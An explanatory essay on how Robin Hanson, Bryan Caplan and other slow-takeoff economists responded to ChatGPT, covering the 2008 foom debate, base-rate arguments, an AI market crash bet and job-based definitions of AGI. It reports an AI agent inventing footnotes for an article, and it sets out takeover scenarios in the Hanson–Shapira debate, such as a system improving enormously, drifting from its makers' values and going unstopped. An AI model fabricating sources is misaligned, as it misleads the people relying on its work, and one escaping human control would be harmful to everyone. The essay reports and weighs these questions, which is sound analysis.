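# How slow-takeoff economists replied to language models after ChatGPT

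## What these economists believed before ChatGPT

The slow-takeoff economists are a small group of economics-minded writers, led by Robin Hanson of George Mason University. Before 2022 they held that human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), was many decades or centuries away and would arrive through broad economic change, with many firms improving together. AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though writers differ on how to test for it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the group had to explain why it was changing its views little or not at all.

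ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system trained to predict text. Engineers have the system predict what comes next in an enormous amount of writing, and adjust it so that its later predictions are slightly better. Language models had existed for years, but mostly researchers and programmers used them. ChatGPT let anybody use one through a chat box, and people found that the same system could draft a letter, explain a tax rule, fix code and attempt an exam question. The famous AI systems before it had mostly done one thing. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, could only play Go. So many people who had thought human-level AI was far off began to wonder whether ChatGPT was an early version of it.

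### When it comes and how fast it goes

There are two questions here, and people often run them together. A timeline is an estimate of the date by which human-level AI will exist. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from minor to dominant in the economy. It is slow if it takes years or decades and involves many firms, and fast if one project does it in days or months. (Usage varies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, has collected, kept "slow" for decades or centuries and "fast" for minutes to days.)

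When a transformation starts and how long it takes are separate questions. Someone could expect little change for ninety years and then a transformation that takes a weekend, or believe that the change has already started and will take thirty years to finish. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people will predictably hear "slow takeoff" as a claim about long timelines. Hanson believed in both long timelines and a slow takeoff, for partly different reasons, so it helps to consider them separately.

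### The 2008 debate

The takeoff half goes back to late 2008, when Hanson argued for weeks with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who shared a blog with him at the time. The subject got the nickname "foom", for the sound of something going up very quickly. As Hanson retells it in *Foom Debate, Again*, Yudkowsky claimed that an AI able to redesign its own mind would have an enormous advantage, so a cheap project in somebody's basement might go from unnoticed to capable of taking over the world in about a weekend. Yudkowsky's precedents were the origin of natural selection and the arrival of human beings. In both cases, a new kind of process for finding good designs appeared and soon outpaced everything before it.

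In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson asked readers what it would take for them to invest in UberTool, a hypothetical firm that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to emerge one day and dominate most industries. Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had already tried something close to this. Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team showed the public its first mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing, set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. He had the right ideas years before almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders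 and users. If AI is like that, a small, isolated project can't get far ahead of the world. Hanson also pointed out that the world's overall growth rate has jumped suddenly and permanently only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that the gains were spread more equally each time.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case missed the point. He cared about how quickly a competitor's output turns back into an input, and Engelbart's loop was weak because the tools got better but the same people still did the thinking. He also called the whole method "reference class tennis", in which everyone picks a favorite set of past cases and stops arguing. Hanson replied that he was claiming only a "useful if weak" starting estimate. Dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years without setting off a jump in growth, he argued, so one more new factor probably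 wouldn't either. His description of the estimate seems fair. Three past jumps are enough to make a fourth look rare, but we can't infer much from them about what a fourth would look like if its cause were a new kind of mind.

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations, human brains scanned and run on computers, and wrote a book about the society they would form. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, and the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that this makes his position less relevant than it was in 2008. But the argument about many small insights doesn't depend on emulations, and his later replies rely on it.

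Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's in economics at George Mason, sided with him, but with a reservation. Writing on the economics commentary site Econlib (2013), he agreed that if superintelligence came, it would come gradually and in many places at once, but he was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. He argued that very clever people don't seem to get any cleverer over time, even those who study intelligence for a living, and that processes that feed on themselves eventually level off. Readers objected in the comments that programs can be edited while people can't edit their own brains, and that the leveling off might still happen far above human intelligence. Neither objection would have moved Caplan much, because his fallback was "I'll believe it when I see it." He often makes public bets, and has since bet money on his doubts about AI.

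### Where the century came from

None of this gives a date for human-level AI. The best source for one is AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview that Asya Bergal and Robert Long recorded in September 2019. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries (he later settled on 2150). He also thought the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones.

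AI researchers, when surveyed, tended to say that human-level AI was forty or fifty years away. Hanson distrusted these estimates. When one survey asked when most people would lose their jobs, the dates were about twice as far off. He took this as a sign of inconsistency, because once computers can do everything more cheaply, employers will use them. He thought people are overconfident about things they picture abstractly and from a distance, and notice the obstacles only when they look at something particular. So he preferred to ask researchers who had spent twenty years in one area of AI how far it had come in that time, and to project forward from there. In 2012 the same reasoning had given him an estimate of at least a century at the going rate of progress.

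The first step is odd, because economists who expect gradual change usually insist that diffusion, the spread of a technology from first working versions to ordinary use, is slow. Slow diffusion would produce exactly this gap between the day machines can do the work and the day people lose their jobs, so the researchers may have been less muddled than Hanson thought.

Hanson's argument next turns to lumpiness, his term for how far progress comes in a few big jumps instead of many small steps. Suppose the average estimate for human-level AI is 200 years. If it will arrive in one jump that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or about 2.5% over the next five years. Hanson granted that half a percent a year is high enough to do something about now. If it needs a great many small steps, the date might move by 10% either way, to 180 or 220 years, and the chance of it arriving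 in the next five years is close to zero. He thought the evidence favored small steps. The most cited papers in any academic field collect only a modest share of its citations, and the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He admitted that AlphaGo was a jump, but said it was no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

Smooth progress narrows the range around an estimate but doesn't determine the estimate itself. If ten years of work remained, smooth progress would justify a fairly confident forecast of ten years. Hanson's estimate therefore depended on the claim that AI in 2019 still had most of the way to go, which he based on the experience of researchers in the field. He added that their past rates of progress are a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay roughly the same.

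Bergal suggested forecasting from the growth of computing power instead. Hanson replied that computers had long since passed the processing power of a cockroach and still couldn't do everything a cockroach does. He thought the human brain is smart because it contains many tools that are each only partly general, and that the small, messy ones matter as much as the central ones. But he said Bergal's alternative would be reasonable for someone who thought that the present kind of machine learning system could do basically everything, given enough size, data and computing power. He didn't think so in 2019. Three years later, many people took ChatGPT as evidence that it could.

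Hanson did suggest a way of finding out, which was to keep tracking ratings of how automated jobs are and watch for a break in the trend. In O*NET, a US government database of occupations, people have rated about 800 kinds of job from one to five for how automated each is. Hanson had been studying about twenty years of these ratings. Some 25 mostly mundane features of a job predicted half of the variation in how automated it was, and that had hardly changed over the period. Changes in how automated a job was had almost no effect on how many people did it or what they earned.

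He acknowledged that such a series doesn't separate AI from other machines, and said that most automation has nothing to do with AI research. It also records only effects that have already happened, so it gives little warning of a sudden jump. That limitation matters little to someone already convinced that sudden jumps are rare, but it is nearly the whole problem for someone who takes Yudkowsky's scenario seriously, because the jobs data would look normal until the weekend the jump happened.

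### Gradual, but soon

Paul Christiano is the clearest example of someone who expected a gradual takeoff but not a long wait before it. He is an AI researcher who once led OpenAI's language model alignment team (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend). His 2018 essay defended slow takeoff, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the "gradualist torch" as passing from Hanson to him. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

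Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. In a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he works through an example. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that world output is just what people make plus what AI makes, and suppose the AI part triples every year. Set the human part at 1. The total first doubles within a year when AI goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, the AI part was 1/81, or about 1% of the human part, and the total was about 1.01. Output therefore roughly doubled over those four years as well, and a little growth in the human part would make it a full doubling. This counts as a slow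 takeoff, even though AI goes from producing about 1% as much as people to producing three times as much in five years.

In his 2018 essay, Christiano wrote that slow takeoff seems to mean "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner", since weaker systems would already be changing the economy before the strongest ones existed. In 2021, Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous. Christiano's view still differed greatly from that of Hanson, who thought there was nothing close to prepare for.

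The forecast dates are even further apart. In a 2023 podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 to AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture roughly a billion times the energy of all the sunlight reaching Earth. He thought AI that does people's jobs would come a couple of years before that. He described the numbers as old and "pretty made up", and said the 40% probably dated from around ChatGPT's release or earlier. He used one of the economists' own arguments to reach them. He thought that even a model far larger than the best of 2023 might well need a great deal of work before it fitted into most jobs, because people would have to gather new data and change workflows. He expected that work to add years, while Hanson, who started from a different estimate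 of how much was left to invent, put the timeline in centuries.

So believing in gradual change isn't enough to put someone in this group. Hanson belongs to it on both questions. He worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to *Robin Hanson*, his author page at Reason, so he is less of an outsider to AI than the label "economist" suggests. *Robin D. Hanson*, his faculty biography at George Mason University, credits him with pioneering prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. That fits with his wish to settle disagreements about AI with bets. Caplan also belongs, and is the more thorough doubter of the two. Christiano doesn't belong, and neither do Benjamin Moll, a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics, and Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Moll and Acemoglu share some of the group's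 arguments about AI and the economy, but that doesn't commit them to Hanson's century-long timeline.

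## The argument that AI booms recur and fade

In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out, Hanson responded to the alarm over it by restating his position in a post titled *AI Risk, Again*. He wrote that bursts of alarm about automation have come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, new demonstrations showed machines doing things they had never done, and many people feared that machines would soon take over all human work. "They were, of course, very wrong," he added. Liron Shapira, who later hosted the podcast Doom Debates, disputed this passage in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023).

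In *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Hanson said he had once been caught up in the excitement himself. In the early 1980s he read that AI was about to transform the economy, and in 1984 he left the University of Chicago with two master's degrees and went to Silicon Valley to join in. Much of the excitement then was about expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. He counted similar booms in the 1910s, 1930s and 1960s, and a scare in the 1820s that machines would take all the jobs. He thought the boom that began in the 2010s was past its peak, but the interview came out on 24 November 2022, six days before ChatGPT.

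### Better pipes

Hanson had made a more detailed case in 2016 in *This AI boom will also bust*, when the excitement was about deep learning, a way of training many-layered networks on large amounts of data. He compared an improvement that makes every kind of pipe cheaper to build and maintain with one that helps only the very largest pipes. The second makes for a spectacular demonstration and gets into the news, but most of the value of pipes is in small ones, so the economy gains much less from it.

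Hanson thought deep learning helped most where a firm had masses of data and skilled people to handle it. He cited a computer scientist's remark that most firms asking for advanced AI really need linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, on cleaned-up data. Managers were pushing their staff to use new methods they didn't understand themselves, and he thought the waste on small problems might cancel out the gains from the few big successes.

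The researchers Frey and Osborne had estimated in 2013 that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson argued that a change that big would create value equal to a substantial fraction of the world economy, so the industry behind it would quickly become enormous, and attempts to use the new methods would succeed at an astonishing rate. Instead, he was hearing that most attempts did worse than the old methods. Even self-driving cars wouldn't change his mind, because replacing most drivers over a few decades would be within the normal range for automation. The change would be clearly outside that range only if another ten jobs that big were automated in the same period.

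Hanson's reasoning was sensible for the AI of 2016, but his forecast that the boom "must soon bust" was wrong. Ten years later NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for a single quarter, up 110% in a year. Language models also fit his pipe comparison badly. In 2016, a company that wanted deep learning usually needed its own data and its own specialists. ChatGPT's developer trains one model at great expense, and then anybody can use it for a small job like rewriting an email, without cleaning any data. That is much closer to an improvement in all pipes. Some of the obstacles Hanson listed remain. Making good use of a better prediction can still mean reorganizing the firm, and departments still don't like giving up control of their data.

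In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm (GPT-4 got an A that March), Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He allowed that AI might be an exception but doubted it, and said the enthusiasm looked like mass hysteria. He didn't list the technologies behind the 95%, and such a list would be hard to compile because it depends on whose promises count. The figure also measures performance against promises, so a technology could fall far short of its promoters' claims and still change how most people work.

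### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Every few decades, machines do something striking that they couldn't do before.
2. Each time, many people infer that machines will soon do nearly all human work.
3. Each time so far, those people have been wrong.
4. The present case doesn't differ from the earlier ones in any way that matters.

So the people who now think full automation is near are probably wrong too.

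The demonstrations are real, but the number of earlier booms depends on what counts as one. In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that they came in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, which doesn't quite match his 2022 list. The scares before the 1940s were about machinery in general, since there were no electronic computers yet. Counting the boom of the 2010s as a failure would assume the conclusion, because that boom is the one in dispute. That leaves about five earlier cases on a generous count and two on a strict one.

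A handful of failures can't make the next success very unlikely. An old rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace gives the chance of success after *n* straight failures, with nothing else to go on, as 1 in (*n* + 2). That is 1 in 7, or about 14%, after five failures, and 25% after two. Hanson gave a similar figure in the Future of Life Institute interview. He said that after five false alarms, the chance this time is maybe no more than one in five, which he granted could be worth paying attention to.

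Predictions of full automation based on a striking demonstration have usually failed because people took one skill as a sign of all the others. Hanson told AI Impacts that people in the 1960s thought a machine able to play chess would have to be smart, and so could do anything. They hadn't appreciated how many kinds of task there are. This parallel is weaker for language models because their skills are so broad. It still partly holds, because a chat box is a simplified setting in which the question arrives complete and someone else has to act on the answer.

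Nobody disputes that the earlier predictions of full automation were wrong, but Shapira argues in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that we can learn nothing about AI risk from this. He thinks AI would improve rapidly and out of control once it passed a threshold somewhere around human-level intelligence, and he compares the present to a pile of uranium just short of a chain reaction. Below the threshold, nothing dramatic happens, however many times people get frightened. He seems right that the old scares are no guide to what would happen beyond the threshold. But they do show that people have been bad at judging from a demonstration whether the threshold is near.

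The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the present case isn't different. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hanson described what would show that it was. If investors saw a transformation coming, they would bid up the computers best suited to the new technology and the firms likely to own the software, and the wages of people with the right skills would rise. Customers would also be paying to use the technology. In late 2022 he thought AI had hardly moved the value of the computer industry, and that technology shares had risen less dramatically than in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

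Since then, buyers have spent heavily on the kind of computer he had in mind, as NVIDIA's sales show. But Hanson says the dot-com boom produced similar signs before it crashed. High spending shows that investors expect a lot, and they have been wrong before. Revenue from customers is better evidence, because customers pay for what the product does now.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Hanson's argument takes the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of the details of this one. It is hard to decide which cases are similar. If AI belongs with past automation scares, the chance that it will live up to the predictions is perhaps 1 in 7. If it belongs with Caplan's hyped technologies, the chance is at most 1 in 20. And if it belongs with farming and industry in the long history of economic growth, Hanson himself expects a transformation. In *AI Risk,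 Again* he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months. He thought AI was the most likely cause.

In a 2023 reply, Shapira asked for a rule for deciding when a trend applies. If somebody accidentally dropped a 100-megaton bomb on New York and we wanted to know whether humanity would die out, it would be silly to object that past economic transitions took much longer than a few minutes. Shapira suspects that we know this only because we have already thought about how bombs work, and that using the outside view always requires some thinking of that kind first. A commenter, evidently Hanson, answered that Shapira called these estimates arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating the rates, only an appeal to uncertainty. This complaint is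 fair. Shapira replied that simple designs for very powerful AI probably exist and asked why the path to one should be long, but this doesn't give a rate either.

Hanson and Shapira debated this at length in July 2024. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his probability of AI doom at around 50% and Hanson's at under 1%. While preparing, he had listed the question of whether many other outside views are possible, according to Doom Debates' *Preparing for my AI Doom Debate with Robin Hanson*. The transcript in Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024) suggests that they are. Hanson measures the last three eras of growth by world output, but for the time before humans he uses the size of animal brains, and for the time before brains, the size of genomes. When Shapira called this a significant change of metric, Hanson said he had looked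 for the best thing he could find, and was fine with anyone who preferred not to project back that far. But choosing brains or genomes requires a theory of what mattered for growth, which the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another objection, from a reader commenting under Caplan's post, is that someone who applies the base rate (how often something has happened in similar past cases) will be right more than 95% of the time but will "miss every transformative technology until it's too obvious to ignore". For example, Hanson went to Silicon Valley in 1984 for AI and hypertext publishing, the forerunner of the World Wide Web. Someone strictly following Caplan's rule would have dismissed both and stayed in Chicago. AI disappointed Hanson, but the web took off about ten years later.

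In the debate, Shapira asked what Hanson's method would have predicted about humans a million years ago. Hanson said that a good observer could have noticed early humans copying useful habits from each other faster than other animals did, and could have expected growth to speed up, though probably not in the sudden steps that followed. Shapira suggested that the method is mostly right because huge disruptions are rare, and that it isn't good at noticing one. Hanson didn't really deny this, but answered that past accelerations were visible once they had begun, that people now track world growth in detail, and that the next acceleration would take about five years, not a weekend. Because an observer watching the wrong thing, such as all mammals together, could have missed the rise of humans, Hanson watches for what he cares about most, which is when AI takes most jobs.

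Shapira thinks that will be too late, and gives tigers as an example. They had decades of warning during the Industrial Revolution, but they adapt by natural selection, which takes hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson replied that people have good ways of monitoring threats and coordinating against them, while other species had very poor ones. Shapira later argued that Hanson's own theory allows for a faster change. Hanson holds that growth has depended more on how fast innovations spread than on how fast people invent them, and inside a single giant AI they would spread almost instantly. That is true inside the AI, but new factories and supply chains would still take time to build.

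With these replies, Hanson needs the record of past booms only to justify waiting until an exception starts to show, and no longer to identify the exception in advance. But as with the job automation ratings, waiting is safe only if takeoff is slow.

Hanson's figure of under 1% comes from a separate argument, which lists seven things that would all have to happen for disaster. These include one system improving enormously, its values drifting away from its makers' values, nobody stopping it, and no other AI opposing it. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. Shapira objected that they aren't independent, since a vastly more capable system is much harder to stop. Hanson replied that Shapira would then have to name the underlying event that makes them happen together. Shapira's answer would be a large jump in intelligence, which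 Hanson doesn't expect.

### How much evidence an exception needs

A forecaster can start from the base rate and still revise it when there is evidence about AI. If Caplan's figure is right and 5% of hyped technologies turn out to be real exceptions, the odds that any one of them is an exception are 1 to 19. Bayes' rule is the standard way of revising a probability in light of evidence. Under this rule, an observation that is ten times as likely if AI is an exception as if it isn't multiplies the odds by ten. The odds become 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34%.

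Suppose that out of 2,000 hyped technologies, 100 are exceptions and 1,900 are disappointments, and that some sign appears in half of the exceptions and one in twenty of the disappointments. Then 50 exceptions and 95 disappointments show the sign. A technology that shows it is still more likely to disappoint, but its chance of being an exception is now about one in three, so it would be a mistake to plan as if that chance were still one in twenty.

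Evidence that deserves a factor of ten is hard to find. Hanson's point, put in these terms, is that impressive demonstrations occur in every boom, so they deserve a factor of about one and leave the estimate at 5%. This is a good argument against overreacting to a demonstration, but it works less well against evidence that the earlier booms lacked. An expert system of the 1980s needed specialists to write new rules for each subject, while a single language model handles law, programming and marketing without being rebuilt. Nobody has measured how much more likely that breadth is in a real exception than in an ordinary boom. A factor of three would raise 5% to about 14%, and a factor of a hundred would raise it to 84%.

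Much of the money counted in AI companies' sales, chip orders and investment is the same money, so treating them as three separate signs and multiplying by ten for each would greatly overstate the case. Caplan's starting figure is reasonable, but he may have been wrong to treat it as nearly settling the argument.

### A market crash and a long wait for AGI

People who call AI a "hype cycle" may mean that investment will crash or that AGI is far off. These claims are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. Investors abandoned internet companies in the dot-com crash, but the internet kept spreading. AI companies could likewise fail while AI kept improving, for instance if competition pushed prices below costs. AI could also stay well short of human level for a century and still be worth paying for, as most software is. A crash would leave less money for research and might delay AGI,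 but someone who predicts a crash still has to give separate reasons for thinking AGI is far off.

Two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do good as effectively as they can, made a bet about an AI crash. One of them, who writes as Remmelt, had put the chance of a large fall in AI investment and AI shares within five years at 80% or more in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024). The following spring he looked for someone to bet against him, but had trouble defining a crash. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, he considered a 40% slump in venture capital for AI start-ups, a 30% slump in subscriptions, or data center companies being unable to cover their debts.

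Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, took him up on it. Under the terms that Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, announced on 8 May 2025, a crash means that at least two of these three things happen by the end of 2026:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or for 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or for 2026 is below $400 million.
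- Nvidia's data center revenue in any one quarter is below $8.5 billion.

If there is a crash, Abramovitch pays $25,000, and if there isn't, Remmelt pays $5,000. The bet is fair if the chance of a crash is 5,000 divided by 30,000, or about 17%. Remmelt at first thought the chance was about 25%, so he expected to gain $2,500 on average. Eleven days later he lowered his estimate to 12.5%, which meant an expected loss of $1,250, but he stuck to the commitment. Abramovitch thought the chance was about 4%, mostly because of possible fraud or turmoil at one of the companies.

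The bet's terms were all about revenue, so AI shares could have halved without triggering it, as long as customers kept paying. A reader asked why, when Remmelt thought a crash would most likely hit investment and might leave subscriptions mostly intact. Remmelt and Abramovitch explained that the terms were a compromise. Remmelt had suggested thresholds for venture capital deals and Anthropic's valuation, but Abramovitch didn't want to lose because of interest rates, tariffs or a general market fall, and one very large funding round could distort an investment total. Remmelt had also asked for long odds, and had to accept a stricter definition in return.

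Early in 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had both already passed their thresholds for 2025 and 2026, so low sales at Nvidia alone could no longer meet the bet's definition of a crash. Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter were also more than twelve times its threshold. Abramovitch wrote that he had asked Remmelt for payment and would be happy to make a similar bet again.

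Remmelt lost the bet, but his broader forecast was a crash by 2029, which could still happen. Both men had said from the start that they expected AI to develop more gradually than people predicting AGI in 2027 did. Abramovitch bet against a crash because he thought the products were already useful enough to keep their customers, whether or not AGI was close.

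## Dating AGI by the jobs machines do instead of by test scores

Remmelt and Abramovitch could settle their bet from company accounts without agreeing on what AGI is. Anyone who forecasts AGI, however, has to define it, and the definition can move the date by decades. Hanson told Shapira that he watches for AI taking most jobs, which fits his definition that human-level AI has arrived when machines do most of the paid work that people now do. This rule is the labor-automation criterion. An AI could pass every law exam and still not meet it, because firms might keep employing lawyers, and lawyers are a small part of the workforce anyway.

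### What the rule requires

Suppose an insurance company is thinking of using AI to handle claims. Four things might be true of the AI, and people often treat one as proof of another:

- It scores well on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, made from old claims.
- It can do the job. It handles real claims from start to finish, including the ones with missing papers and a customer who keeps changing the story.
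- It is cheaper than a claims handler, after the company has paid for the computing, the checking and the mistakes.
- It holds the job. The company has switched over, and people no longer handle the claims.

Machines meet this criterion only when they actually do the jobs across most of the economy. An AI can do well on a benchmark for insurance claims but fail to handle a real one, or handle real claims but cost more than a person. Even a capable, cheap AI can go unused because it doesn't fit the company's other systems or a regulator wants a human signature.

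"Most of the paid work" could mean most kinds of job, most workers or most of the wages. These can differ a lot, since a few occupations employ millions of people and many employ very few. The phrase "that people now do" is also a problem. In the early nineteenth century most Americans worked on farms. Machines have since taken over most of that work, and the farmers' descendants have other jobs. Someone who wrote the rule in 1820 and applied it literally would have to count the mechanization of farming as the arrival of human-level AI. The simplest fix is to count how many people still work at all.

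### The bet with Barnett

Hanson has a bet with Matthew Barnett, who has written about AI and economic growth for the research group Epoch AI, on whether brain emulations or other kinds of AI will automate more human work. They will judge the bet only once US labor force participation is below 10%. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The news site Futurism put it at about 61.9% in 2026, so more than five in every six people now in the labor force would have to leave it.

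This is a very strict version of the criterion, because people looking for work count as participants. If machines took half of all jobs tomorrow and everyone who lost one kept applying for others, the participation rate wouldn't change.

The strictness makes the bet easy to judge, because the participation rate is a government statistic that the bettors can look up. Hanson made a similar bet with Joshua Fox, at even odds, that is harder to judge. The loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in stock market funds has grown to. They would judge the bet when human-level machines first control more computing power than people do, counting brains as computers. Somebody would have to decide which machines were general, which were human-level, and how much computing a brain does. Hanson and Fox agreed to call the bet off if questions like these became too hard to answer.

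Both bets are about which kind of AI comes first, not when AGI will arrive. Barnett asked forecasters on the site Metaculus *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and by the autumn of 2024 the 71 people who had answered gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview from about 2026, Hanson still saw a "substantial chance" that emulations would be the first human-level AI, though he had come to fear that they were further off than he had hoped.

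His reason for favoring emulations also helps explain why he distrusts test scores. When he made the bet with Fox, he argued that the economy has adapted closely to the details of human minds, so a new kind of mind that inherits those details has a strong advantage over one that engineers build from scratch. If he is right, a machine could match people on the part of a job that a test covers and still lack many things the job requires but nobody has written down.

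### Chess, benchmarks and GDPval

In *Is AGI Far?*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hanson argued that chess and routine benchmarks poorly predict how AI will do in the economy. He also noted that computing power has grown exponentially while automation has grown steadily. Anyone who had forecast job losses from computer speed would have been badly wrong for decades.

He had given AI Impacts part of the reason in 2019, when he said that experienced researchers can list the simplifying assumptions that made a problem like Go easier. In Go, the rules never change, both players can see the whole board, the game ends with a clear winner, and a program can practice against itself millions of times at no risk. Few jobs are like this. A benchmark for office work usually brings back some of these simplifications, because whoever writes it chooses the question, supplies the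 information and decides what a good answer looks like, while in a real job the employee does much of this.

OpenAI tried to get around the problem with GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says that building it took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. Shortly after GDPval's release, GPT-5.2 matched the human professionals on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. But in February 2026 the economic effects of AI were still muted. Epoch AI's explanation is that benchmarks have to be quick and easy to run repeatedly, which limits them to clean tasks with a definite end.

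The quiet economy doesn't prove this by itself. GDPval could be an accurate measure of what models can do, and companies could simply be slow to use them. Better evidence comes from three pieces of the Epoch AI writer's own work that he tried to hand over to AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each:

- Claude Code built a working web page for a complicated economic model, but many of the model's predictions came out wrong.
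- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article which, after two rounds of comments, still had so many small errors that he preferred to start again.
- ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text of a finished article into a newsletter, which Claude had failed to do, and then made up the footnotes.

This is one person's judgment of three tasks, and models have improved a great deal since, so we can't use it to judge what AI can do now. But it shows that models could match professionals on GDPval while others released around the same time couldn't be trusted to publish an article, a tedious job that takes the writer about two hours.

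In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* cited findings that AI was still failing more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Testing AI on whole projects gave a very different impression from testing it on separate tasks, and whole projects are closer to what an employer pays for. Since both are tests, Hanson's complaint can't be that tests are useless.

Even if an AI scored perfectly on every task in a job, the job might not disappear. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by thinking up questions. If Claude became better at this than they are, they would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions on the spot, and that would become the bottleneck. The writer guesses that this kind of shift can continue for a surprisingly long time, because people often don't know what else a job involves until the obvious part is automated.

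### The same researchers, 69 years apart

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 shows most clearly how much the definition matters. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The averaged forecasts give a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

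An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for machines outperforming people at every task and for full automation of labor ought to be close. But researchers surveyed in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put full automation 122 years away, nearly three times as far off as the other milestone. Hanson had complained about this earlier gap, though he remembered it as a factor of about two. By 2023 the ratio was almost four.

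Both questions in the 2023 survey included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Slow adoption therefore can't explain the gap between the researchers' answers unless many of them ignored the instruction, which Grace and colleagues think is possible. This seems to strengthen Hanson's charge of inconsistency.

It is harder to say which date deserves more trust. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Hanson would expect better answers from people who have just thought about particular jobs. But someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may overestimate how long the rest will take. Small changes in wording affected the answers even when the definition stayed the same. On the question about tasks, respondents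 asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34.

The dates aren't very stable either. A year earlier, the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164. The labor-automation criterion depends on which jobs machines actually do, while 2116 is an estimate of when they could do them. On these researchers' numbers, machines would hold most jobs only after 2116, unless they took over most occupations long before the last few could be automated.

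The last few tasks can take a long time to automate. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. In the median forecast, AI had an even chance of being able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% within 50.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a more recent survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It asked about both AI's abilities and the labor market. Economists gave a 14% chance to extremely rapid progress by 2030. In that scenario, as Futurism describes it, AI could do years of research in days, make prize-winning music and journalism, and act as independently as a chief executive. Most people would call that AGI, yet the economists expected that if it happened, US labor force participation would be 59.3% in 2030,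 less than three percentage points below its current level.

### Definitions people use now

The blogger Scott Alexander forecasts separately when AI will be able to do most jobs and when it will actually do them. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the time from then until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives even odds that it lasts less than ten years. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s.

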